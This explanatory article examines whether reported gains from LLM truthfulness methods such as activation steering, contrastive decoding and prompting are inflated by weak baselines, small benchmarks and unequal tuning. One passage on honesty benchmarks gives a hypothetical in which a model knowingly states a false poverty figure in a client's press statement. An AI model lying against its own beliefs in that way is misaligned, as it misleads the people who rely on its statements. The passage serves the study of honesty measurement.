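# Are the reported gains of truthfulness and honesty methods inflated by weak baselines?

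## What the methods do and how their gains are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and part of what they write is false. To make a model more truthful, developers can retrain it or use inference-time methods, which leave its trained weights unchanged and instead alter its internal signals, how it picks the next token, or its prompt. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, puts the gains that earlier papers reported for inference-time methods at 10 to 30 percentage points on the standard test of truthfulness. Each gain is the method's score minus the score of a baseline chosen by the researchers, usually the unmodified model but sometimes a simpler technique.

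A much-cited experiment shows how much that choice matters. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The unmodified model scored 30.5 out of 100. The paper's method, which shifts the model's internal activations while it answers, raised the score to 43.5. But in the same table, few-shot prompting scored 49.5 with no change inside the model, only worked question-and-answer examples placed before each question.

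The method gains 13 points against the weaker baseline and loses 6 against the stronger one, and both figures are correct. The 13-point gain is the relevant evidence on whether anything inside the model bears on truth and can be manipulated. For someone who wants truer answers, the 6-point loss is a reason to write a better prompt instead. Much of the dispute over truthfulness methods is about how many published gains rest on the easier comparison.

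### Truthfulness is not honesty

Truthfulness is whether what a model says is true, and honesty is whether what it says matches what it appears to believe, but papers in this area use the two terms almost interchangeably. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction testable by taking a model's belief to be its answer to a neutral question, provided that it gives consistent answers to related questions. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from this belief and that the model intends somebody to accept.

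Suppose a model, asked neutrally, answers that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), but then writes in a press statement for a client that the rate was below 5%. The press statement is a lie because it contradicts the model's accurate belief. A model can also give a false answer without being dishonest, for example if it has absorbed a superstition from its training text and answers, however the question is worded, that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-3 model gave this answer when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked it the question in *TruthfulQA*.

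A truthfulness score cannot separate the two cases, because it depends only on the statement. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often treat such scores as measures of honesty. Inference-time intervention (ITI) had a motivation close to honesty but was evaluated on the truth of the model's output. A classifier using LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 points more often than the model produced true ones. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it says, and they released their code under the name "honest_llama". But reading their gain as a gain in honesty requires assuming that the model already had the right answer, and Lin and colleagues had warned that nobody could yet settle such a question systematically.

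### Steering: moving the activations

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The models are transformers, which carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information from earlier tokens and add their results to the token's vector. ITI intervenes on some of these heads.

Li and colleagues first turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They fed the pairs to the model and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head they then trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from that head's output alone. Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in the fourteenth layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs not used to train it. They kept the *K* heads with the most accurate probes and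 left the rest untouched.

Each selected head also needs a direction to move in. The version that worked best takes the average activation over true answers, subtracts the average over false ones, and uses the resulting vector. While the model writes its answer, ITI replaces the output *a* of each selected head, at every token, with

a′ = a + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the "truthful" direction, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. With α = 15, the intervention shifts each selected head's activations fifteen standard deviations in the truthful direction. The layer then adds up the outputs of all its heads as usual. Since the shift is the same for every token, it takes almost no compute.

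The strength is hard to choose. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the number of heads *K* or the strength α, so they swept over both and settled on *K* = 48 and α = 15. The score rises with strength up to a point, then falls because the model answers "I have no comment" to more and more questions. Using ITI therefore involves a search over settings that an unmodified model doesn't have.

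### Contrastive decoding: subtracting a worse model

Other methods act at the output end. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule turns those probabilities into a choice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running two models side by side, a large "expert" and a small "amateur", and scoring each token *w* by

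score(w) = log E(w) − log A(w)

where E(w) and A(w) are the probabilities that the expert and the amateur assign to it. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction should remove the habits they share and leave what only the larger model has learned. The aim at this stage was fluent news, encyclopedia text and stories. Truthfulness came later.

Without a safeguard, the subtraction can score implausible tokens too high and obvious ones too low, and Li and colleagues give an example of each. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the expert assigned the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the amateur assigned it a far lower one, so the token scored higher than any sensible continuation. After "unic", both models assigned a probability of about 99% to the ending "orn", so the difference was nearly zero and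 the correct token scored badly.

Their remedy is the plausibility constraint. It discards every token whose probability under the expert falls below a fixed fraction β of the top token's probability:

keep w only if E(w) ≥ β · max E

Li and colleagues set β to 0.1, which rules out "NetMessage". After "unic", the top token, "orn", has a probability of 0.99. No other token can reach the cutoff of 0.099, so "orn" is the only candidate left and the contrast has no effect.

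The constraint can change the output even without the contrast. Under random sampling, it removes unlikely tokens that would occasionally have been drawn, which brings the output closer to greedy decoding. It has no effect by itself under greedy decoding, because the top token always survives. Comparing "contrast plus constraint" with plain sampling therefore does not show which part produced the gain.

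*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the next-token prediction of an earlier layer of the same model instead of a second model's prediction. At each step, it picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The method is based on the idea that facts enter the prediction in later layers. In the paper's illustration, the wrong answer "Seattle" keeps roughly the same probability from layer to layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in later layers.

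In models that read images as well as text, the amateur is usually the same model with a disturbed input. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, write the common form as

(1 + α) · z − α · z* = z + α · (z − z*)

where z is the token's raw score with the normal input and z* its raw score with the disturbed one. The disturbance may be noise on the image, a misleading instruction in the prompt, or the removal of the most informative parts of the picture. The right-hand side shows what the method assumes: that the gap between the two runs, z − z*, points away from invented objects.

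### Prompting: changing only the text

The remaining methods need no access to the model's internals. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason before it answers. In self-critique, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, which requires a second pass.

These are the obvious alternatives to steering and contrastive decoding, but the line between a "prompted" and an "unmodified" model is blurry. The default prompt of Lin and colleagues already contains several trivia questions with answers, chosen to be unlike TruthfulQA. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) puts six worked examples before every question, for both the baseline and the method under test. The few-shot prompting in the ITI experiment was stronger, because its examples came from TruthfulQA itself.

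This affects how to read the score of 49.5. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that few-shot scores would overstate how truthful a model is in real use. A prompt full of TruthfulQA items shows the model that the test consists of trick questions. The objection is fair, and it also applies to ITI, which learned its directions from the same benchmark. In this comparison, both methods used 5% of the questions, while the unmodified model used none.

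### How TruthfulQA turns answers into scores

Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions to draw out what they call imitative falsehoods, errors that a model makes because people often write them. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The benchmark has free-answer and multiple-choice forms.

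In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence using greedy decoding, and a judge marks it. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100% for truth. The judge therefore also marks whether each answer is informative, and most papers report a combined score. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) illustrates the calculation with a model that is 80% true and 90% informative, which scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Uninformative answers can lower the combined score sharply. In a table in *Listen to the Layers* (2026), one model using DoLa is 82.75% true but only 33.25% informative, and its combined score is 27.51%.

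Sun reports the share of answers that are both true and informative, which can differ from the product of the two averages. Refusals are true but uninformative, so the product overstates this share. If every uninformative answer in the 80-and-90 example is true, the share with both properties is 70%, not 72%. The gap grows with more refusals and can reverse a result. Chuang and colleagues list the unmodified LLaMA-33B as 62.5% true and 69.0% informative, with a combined score of 31.7. The product would be 43.1, so 31.7 appears to be the share of answers with both properties. For contrastive decoding on the same model, they list 81.5% true, 45.0% informative and a combined score of 36.7, which is the product. Contrastive decoding gains 5 points in the printed scores, but it loses more than 6 if both combined scores are calculated as products.

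The judge has also changed over time. Lin and colleagues used human judges for their main results and trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them. It agreed with the human verdicts 90 to 96% of the time. OpenAI has since withdrawn the models behind that judge. *Listen to the Layers* uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and Da Silva and colleagues skip the free-answer form because the original judge is no longer available. Scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore come from different judges, so subtracting one from the other is risky.

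The multiple-choice form needs no judge. In its original version, researchers append each answer to the question separately, without showing the model a list of options, and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. Every extra token adds a negative number, so short answers have an advantage. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025), an earlier paper by the researcher who ran the controlled study, gives an example. Three true answers of 9 to 13 tokens overtake two longer false ones in the model's last layers but still score lower than the four-token answer "You will die".

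Three scores come out of these numbers. Take the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?" with four answers and invented probabilities, scaled to add up to 1:

| Answer | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks into pieces | true (best answer) | 0.40 |
| You will need a new mirror | true | 0.12 |
| You will have seven years of bad luck | false | 0.33 |
| Someone in the house will fall ill | false | 0.15 |

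MC1 is 1 if the best true answer is more probable than every false one, and it is 1 here because 0.40 is greater than 0.33. MC2 is the total probability of the true answers, 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. MC3 is the fraction of true answers that are more probable than every false one. It is 0.5 here because only one of the two true answers meets this condition. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all questions.

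A small shift in probability from the first answer to the third would take MC1 from 1 to 0, which is why Chuang and colleagues call it a "winner takes all" metric. MC2 can change even when the ranking of the answers doesn't, so a gain in MC2 alone is somewhat suspect. For example, doubling all the log-probabilities, which amounts to squaring the numbers in the table and rescaling them, raises MC2 from 0.52 to 0.57 without changing the ranking. In *CHAIR*, Sun multiplies the method's scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that this leaves MC1 and MC3 unchanged.

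The labels also don't always mean the same thing. *LoFiT* (2024) defines MC2 as the sum of probabilities, as above. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines MC2 as the share of questions on which the true answers have more total probability than the false ones, and MC3 as the share on which every true answer scores higher than every false one. Under these 2025 definitions, the mirror question scores 1 on MC2 and 0 on MC3, instead of 0.52 and 0.5.

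TruthfulQA's answer lists may also give away the right answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's makers replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They traced the problem to the later practice of showing models all the options at once, which lets a model avoid the ones that paraphrase each other. Nearly all the models they tried did better with two options than with the full list, so they judged past results probably valid. Scoring each answer separately prevents models from comparing options this way. It is less protective when a method was fitted to TruthfulQA's own answers, as ITI was, because the fitting could in principle pick up the same patterns.

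### Ways for a baseline to be weak

A baseline is weak if it would score higher with the tuning, data, compute or correct scoring that the new method received. A weak baseline makes the new method look better than the alternatives it would have to replace. The method may still be useful, as LLaMA-7B did answer more truthfully under ITI. A baseline can be weak in at least six ways.

- Researchers search over many settings for the new method and leave the baseline at its defaults.
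- They omit a simple alternative, as in the ITI results for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where few-shot prompting has no row.
- The baseline uses a poor decoding rule, such as random sampling where greedy decoding makes fewer errors, a pattern that Bendre and colleagues found in image captioning.
- The method learns from labelled examples or runs the model twice, and the baseline gets neither the data nor the extra compute.
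- The model is out of date: the best-known gains came from models of LLaMA-7B's generation, while the newer ones that Sun tested start from 61 to 76% on TruthfulQA.
- Different code scores the two sides, as when DoLa's multiple-choice results summed numbers that, as Da Silva and colleagues point out, were not log-probabilities.

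## How unequal tuning can create a gain

Researchers usually try many versions of a new truthfulness method before they report one, as Li and colleagues did with ITI. This search can inflate the reported gain in two ways. If researchers choose the best version by its score on the test questions, part of that score is luck and disappears on new questions. If they choose it on a separate development set, the improvement carries over to new questions, but the baseline might have improved just as much with the same search.

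### Luck in choosing the best setting

Suppose that a method does nothing useful at any setting. Its true difference from the baseline is zero, but on a finite set of questions the measured difference scatters around zero with a standard deviation σ. With one setting, a gain is as likely as a loss. Someone who tries *k* settings and reports the best will on average see a gain of

κ(k) · σ

where κ(k) is the expected largest value among *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten settings and 2.16 for forty. Since it grows slowly, the first few settings do most of the damage.

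The size of σ depends on how many answers change. A question that both sides get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, therefore compute the noise from the changed answers alone. Each one counts as +1 or −1, and for a useless method the sign is a coin flip. The sum of *m* such flips has a standard deviation of √m, so on a test of *n* questions

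σ = √m / n

One method that Sun tested on TruthfulQA changed 160 of the 817 answers from correct to incorrect or the reverse, so 160 is a realistic value for *m*. That makes σ the square root of 160, which is 12.6 questions or 1.5 percentage points. At the same rate of change, σ is 4.4 points on a test of 100 questions.

| Useless settings tried | κ(k) | Average gain of the best, 817 questions | Average gain of the best, 100 questions |
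|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 3.3 points | 9.6 points |

A gain of two or three points after a search on the test questions is therefore weak evidence that a method works. But luck in such a search is very unlikely to account for all of the 13 points that Li and colleagues reported for ITI. Even if a method changed every answer on TruthfulQA, σ would be only 3.5 points, and the best of forty useless settings would gain 7.6 points on average.

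### Settings that resemble each other

The table assumes that the settings' errors are independent, which overstates the problem. Every setting faces the same questions and the same baseline run, and neighbouring settings often change the same answers. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the expected gain of the best setting shrinks to

κ(k) · σ · √(1 − ρ)

The shared part of the error raises or lowers every setting's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which setting scores highest. When ρ = 1, all forty settings have the same error and the selection effect is zero.

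Hu and Tang measured this resemblance in experiments where a language model rewrote its own instructions. Their figures imply correlations of about 0.40 to 0.56, which would reduce the 2.4-point gain from trying ten settings on TruthfulQA to between 1.6 and 1.8 points. Two nearly equal steering strengths probably resemble each other more than two rewritten prompts do. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be only 0.75 points. The error that the settings share averages out over many papers, but within a single paper an unlucky baseline run makes every setting look good.

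Similarity may also explain why reusing test sets has done less harm than theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Two classifiers were both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Earlier work had re-tested such classifiers on newly collected images and found little or no overfitting to the old ones, despite almost a decade of reuse. This is reassuring about ImageNet, but its validation set has 50,000 images. TruthfulQA is much smaller, so σ is nearly eight times larger there at the same rate of changed answers.

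The effect is easy to observe on small sets of questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the model proposed four rewrites of its instruction per round, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Every round used the same questions. In a pre-registered study, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on held-out ones by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the noise model implied an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the 9.1 that Hu and Tang observed, although it was off by several points in individual settings.

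The same thing happens when the candidates are whole models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated how much picking the highest score on a leaderboard inflates that score. They repeatedly redrew the test questions at random and re-ranked all the models each time, which preserves any correlation between their scores. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

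### What 817 questions can detect

The formula for σ relies on a paired comparison, in which both sides answer the same questions and the analysis looks at the difference on each one. Many papers print only two averages, and a reader who has nothing else must treat them as if they came from separate exams. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the difference between A and B as

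[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to miss the same questions, as they nearly always do when one is a modified version of the other. An unpaired analysis leaves this term out, so it counts differences in question difficulty as noise. For two systems that each score about 60% on TruthfulQA, the unpaired standard error is 2.4 points. With 160 changed answers, the paired standard error is 1.5 points. An unpaired test would need about 2,000 questions to match the precision of a paired test on TruthfulQA's 817.

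For right-or-wrong answers, the usual paired test is McNemar's, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. It ignores the unchanged answers and asks whether the changed ones split too unevenly for chance:

(wins − losses)² / (wins + losses)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 160 changed answers, a method needs at least 93 wins against 67 losses, which is a gain of 3.2 points.

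A true effect of about that size would still go undetected roughly half the time, because bad luck lowers the measured gain as often as good luck raises it. Researchers therefore usually ask what effect they would detect in 80% of experiments. Miller's formula gives

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ = 2.8 · σ

where 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the detection rate at 80%. On TruthfulQA with 160 changed answers, this comes to 4.3 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance per question is often close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At 61% accuracy this rule gives 4.8 points, which is also the figure that Sun reports. To detect an effect of 2 points, the benchmark would need about 3,800 questions at the same rate of change.

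The limit is lower for methods that change fewer answers, falling to 2.7 points with 60 changed answers. Where a model samples its answers at random, researchers can lower the limit further by averaging several answers per question. On HumanEval (164 programming problems), Wang estimates that a typical difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging. Averaging doesn't help on TruthfulQA's free-answer form under greedy decoding, because the model gives the same answer every time.

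Many experiments use far fewer than 817 questions. With 100 questions, the smallest detectable effect is about 12 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) reports that one combination of techniques for answering questions about long videos gained 6.5 points on the 200 questions used during development but only 1.7 on the full set of 900. When Lin drew random subsets of 200 from the 900, 35.8% of them showed a loss instead of a gain. Frequent reversals are expected when an effect is this small, but a researcher with only 200 questions couldn't have known that it was small.

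Significance tests don't remove the luck involved in picking the best setting either. A two-sided 5% test is valid for one setting chosen in advance. If someone tries ten independent settings that have no real effect, the chance that at least one scores significantly above the baseline is 22%. The best setting has to be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Real gains from tuning one side

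Fresh test questions remove the luck but do nothing about an untuned baseline. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how the best score should grow with the search budget. Let V be the development-set score of one randomly chosen setting. The best of *n* trials is at most *v* only if all *n* are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

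E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

with the sum running over all possible scores *v*. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the calculation costs no new experiments.

In an invented example, a randomly chosen setting has a true score of 56, 60 or 64 with equal probability, for both a new method and its baseline. One trial scores 60 on average. Ten trials miss the 64 only 1.7% of the time, so the best of ten scores 63.9 on average. A paper that tries ten settings for the method and one for the baseline will therefore report an average gain of 3.9 points. The gain will persist on any number of new questions, but it will disappear if the baseline also gets ten trials.

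When the distributions differ, which method scores higher can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a convolutional neural network to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher one for larger budgets. After all 50 trials, the network's best score was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%.

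Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning went into published scores. On SciTail, a benchmark for judging whether one scientific statement follows from another, the simplest baseline needed about 2 random trials to match its published accuracy, while the newly proposed model needed about 20. With a larger budget, every model scored well above its published result. Readers could seldom have checked how much tuning was done, since only 10% of fifty papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference gave the number of trials.

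A more recent case comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that most of the claimed speedups over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared when every optimizer was thoroughly tuned.

In practice a search picks up luck and real improvement together. Suppose that the settings' true scores vary with a standard deviation *s* and that each measurement has independent noise *e*. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average setting is

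s² / (s² + e²)

If *s* is 2 points, about 63% of the lead is real with 817 questions, where *e* is 1.5 points, but only 17% is real with 100 questions. The expected-best curve has the same weakness because it uses measured development scores, which reflect luck as well as skill. It describes what a search will find, but that result still has to be confirmed on a separate test set.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to come out too low, because the formula in effect redraws *n* trials from the completed ones with replacement. With ten trials completed and *n* = 10, it misses the best one 35% of the time, even though the researcher found it. Tang and colleagues offered an unbiased version. But when Dodge's group compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's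 Maximum* (2021), the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Both sides accept that the best score depends on the budget, but they disagree about the accuracy of the curve. Researchers still use such curves. For example, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) plots the expected best speedup of optimizers for budgets of 1 to 100 trials.

### When the search range decides the winner

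A comparison can be unfair even when both methods get the same number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues point out that methods have different settings to search, and that years of experience may already have narrowed the sensible range for a familiar method. They doubt there is any simple way to make a comparison fair.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) go further in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, arguing that searching different hyperparameter ranges can support opposite conclusions. They compared two optimizers on an image-recognition task. SGD uses one step size for all of a network's weights, while Adam adapts the step size to each weight. They first repeated a well-known experiment that tuned the step size and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD performed better. When they also tuned ε, a normally tiny constant in Adam's formula,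 the difference disappeared. The confidence intervals did not reveal this problem because each search gave a precise result for its own range.

The wider search range let Adam behave much like SGD with momentum. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of its recent gradients plus ε. Cooper and colleagues ended up searching values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so much larger than the gradients that the divisor was almost the same for every weight. Steering can also reproduce its baseline, because ITI at strength zero is the unmodified model. If the search includes zero, the chosen setting can't score below the baseline on the questions used to choose it.

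As a defence, Cooper and colleagues propose accepting a conclusion only if no other reasonable search within the same time budget would have led to the opposite one. They tested a relaxed version of this rule with 200 random runs per optimizer, repeatedly drawing small groups of runs and recording the majority conclusion in each group. In 79% of the draws, that conclusion was that SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher would accept this result if they required 75% agreement, but would draw no conclusion if they required 80%.

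The procedure protects against contradictory conclusions but doesn't guarantee that the accepted conclusion is true. Its mathematical guarantee also holds only if the allowed search ranges are not too different, so someone must still judge which ranges are reasonable. Cooper and colleagues suggest widening the range until performance starts to fall.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. An easier way to avoid the problem is to make a narrower claim. Fresh questions are enough to test whether "ITI with 48 heads and a strength of 15 beats unmodified LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA", because both systems are fixed. The broader claim that "steering beats prompting" compares the best each approach can do, so testing it also requires a serious search for good prompts.

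## What audits in other areas of machine learning found

A new method can appear to beat a baseline because it was tuned more carefully. To test whether this explains published gains, several research groups gave older baselines the same tuning and conditions as the methods reported to beat them. Most of these audits cover methods for training models, so they apply to truthfulness methods only by analogy. The audits closest to truthfulness methods cover a rule for picking tokens and the detection of false answers.

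### Metric learning: from doubled accuracy to a few points

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into vectors, so that images of the same thing have vectors that lie close together. Image search and face verification both use it. The methods differ mainly in their loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The contrastive loss of 2006, one of the oldest, pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart if they lie too close. Many later papers reported improvements of more than 100% over it.

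Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced part of this progress to a bad baseline. Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seemed to come from one 2016 paper, whose code used half as many pairs as images in each batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. In most later papers, researchers copied the low scores instead of running the old loss themselves.

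Papers also tested the newer losses on stronger networks. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, GoogleNet scored 41.1% before any training on the task, and ResNet50 scored 48.7%. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods built on GoogleNet. Most papers had no development set, and many reported the best test score from any point during training.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses and one variant on the same pretrained network, with the same image cropping and optimizer. For each loss they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting. In every round they used four-fold cross-validation on half of the classes, training on three quarters of those classes, measuring accuracy on the remaining quarter, and rotating. They used the other half only for testing. They then trained ten times with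 each loss's best settings. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Test set | Pretrained network only | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of 12 newer entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 | −0.4 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 | +3.7 |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 | +3.1 |

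An advantage of more than 100% shrank to less than 5%, but the gains on the car and product datasets look real. Picking the best of twelve newer losses on the test set slightly inflates the result, but the 95% confidence intervals extend at most about half a point on either side. These scores come from joining the vectors of four networks. With single networks, the best newer loss leads by 4.9 points on Cars196.

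Identical conditions can also put a method at a disadvantage. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, came last on CUB200 with batches of 32 images but performed about as well as the others when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256. They also changed the network, the cropping, the tuning and the data split at once, so their results don't show how much of the original gap came from tuning alone.

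### Language models: the oldest design gained the most

The clearest before-and-after figures come from language models that predate transformers. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two designs from 2016 (the recurrent highway network and a cell found by automated search). They gave each the same number of parameters and used a tuning program to choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The program ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

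They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty as the model's prediction. Lower perplexity is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, models with about 24 million parameters scored as follows.

| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 20.1 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
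| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. Developers of other new methods also tend to adjust them until they work, without putting the same effort into the baseline.

The 20-point improvement overstates the effect of tuning, because the published LSTM score dates from 2014 and comes from a model without techniques that the 2016 designs used. An LSTM of similar size with those techniques had already reached 69.0. That leaves about 11 points for tuning, which is still enough to reverse the ranking. Melis and colleagues estimated that a 1-point difference was statistically robust, but they could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. That explanation is less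 likely because *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently beat the previous best result by about 1 point with a plain LSTM and different training choices.

On a third dataset, where models predict text character by character, the re-run did not beat the highway network's published record, but Melis and colleagues had trained their models for only about a tenth as long. Transformers have replaced all three of these designs in mainstream language models, so the audit does not show that new designs never help.

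### What remained after equal tuning

In domain generalization, researchers try to make image classifiers work on kinds of pictures missing from the training data, such as sketches when the training set holds photos and paintings. The baseline is plain training, which pools all the training images and minimises the average error. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tried plain training and eight specialised methods with 20 random settings each and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. Plain training beat the best published results they list on all four datasets compared. On pictures of office and household objects, for example, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published result.

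That comparison was unfair in the other direction, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on two of the four datasets had used the smaller ResNet-18. Their benchmark is better evidence because it runs every method on the same network. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints the benchmark's official results for six datasets. Plain training averages 70.9%, and six specialised methods average between 70.0% and 71.8%. The best of them, CORAL, beats plain training by 0.9 points on average, but by 2.2 points on the office and household objects, with standard errors of 0.3.

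*ERM++* (2023) reports that plain training, when tuned further, beat all recent methods on the same benchmark. A baseline that was strong enough for one audit can therefore be too weak for a later one.

Image generators show more variation between methods. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven kinds of generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each kind on each of four datasets, and scored the images by their statistical distance from real ones. No kind scored best on every dataset, and a "bad" kind could beat a "good" one if its settings were searched extensively and the good one's were not.

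Lucic and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models can reach similar scores. Their results support this on handwritten digits, where the original 2014 version scores 6.8 and the best newer one scores 6.7, but not on photographs of celebrities, where the original scores 55.0 and the best newer one scores 30.0. They also chose the best settings by comparing generated images with test images, a practice that Musgrave and colleagues criticise in metric learning.

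*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019) examined recommender systems, the software that suggests products or films. It found that simple methods, some of which just look up similar users or items, could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods that could be reproduced. An earlier version of the study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), attributes the problem to baselines that are too weak for the task or poorly tuned, and notes that such choices spread from paper to paper.

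The pattern continued in the 2025 comparison of optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW, where most claimed speedups disappeared. Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, reports a similar result from a company that uses language models to write faster code for graphics processors. The company's best program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search had started. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had already described the general problem and mentioned similar findings in deep reinforcement learning. They suspected that reviewers' preference for technical novelty leads researchers to credit a new design with gains that came from tuning.

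### An audit of an inference-time method

Min-p sampling is more similar to truthfulness methods than the training methods above are, because it also leaves the trained weights unchanged. It applies the plausibility constraint of contrastive decoding without the contrast, then samples from the remaining tokens. Nguyen and colleagues proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) to produce better and more varied text than the usual samplers do, and the paper was among the highest-rated submissions to a leading conference in 2025.

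*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p. The comparison that used a language model as judge included about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, a common alternative, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. The appendix to *Turning Up the Heat* states that its main tables show the settings with the best overall results for each method, which favours methods with more settings to choose from.

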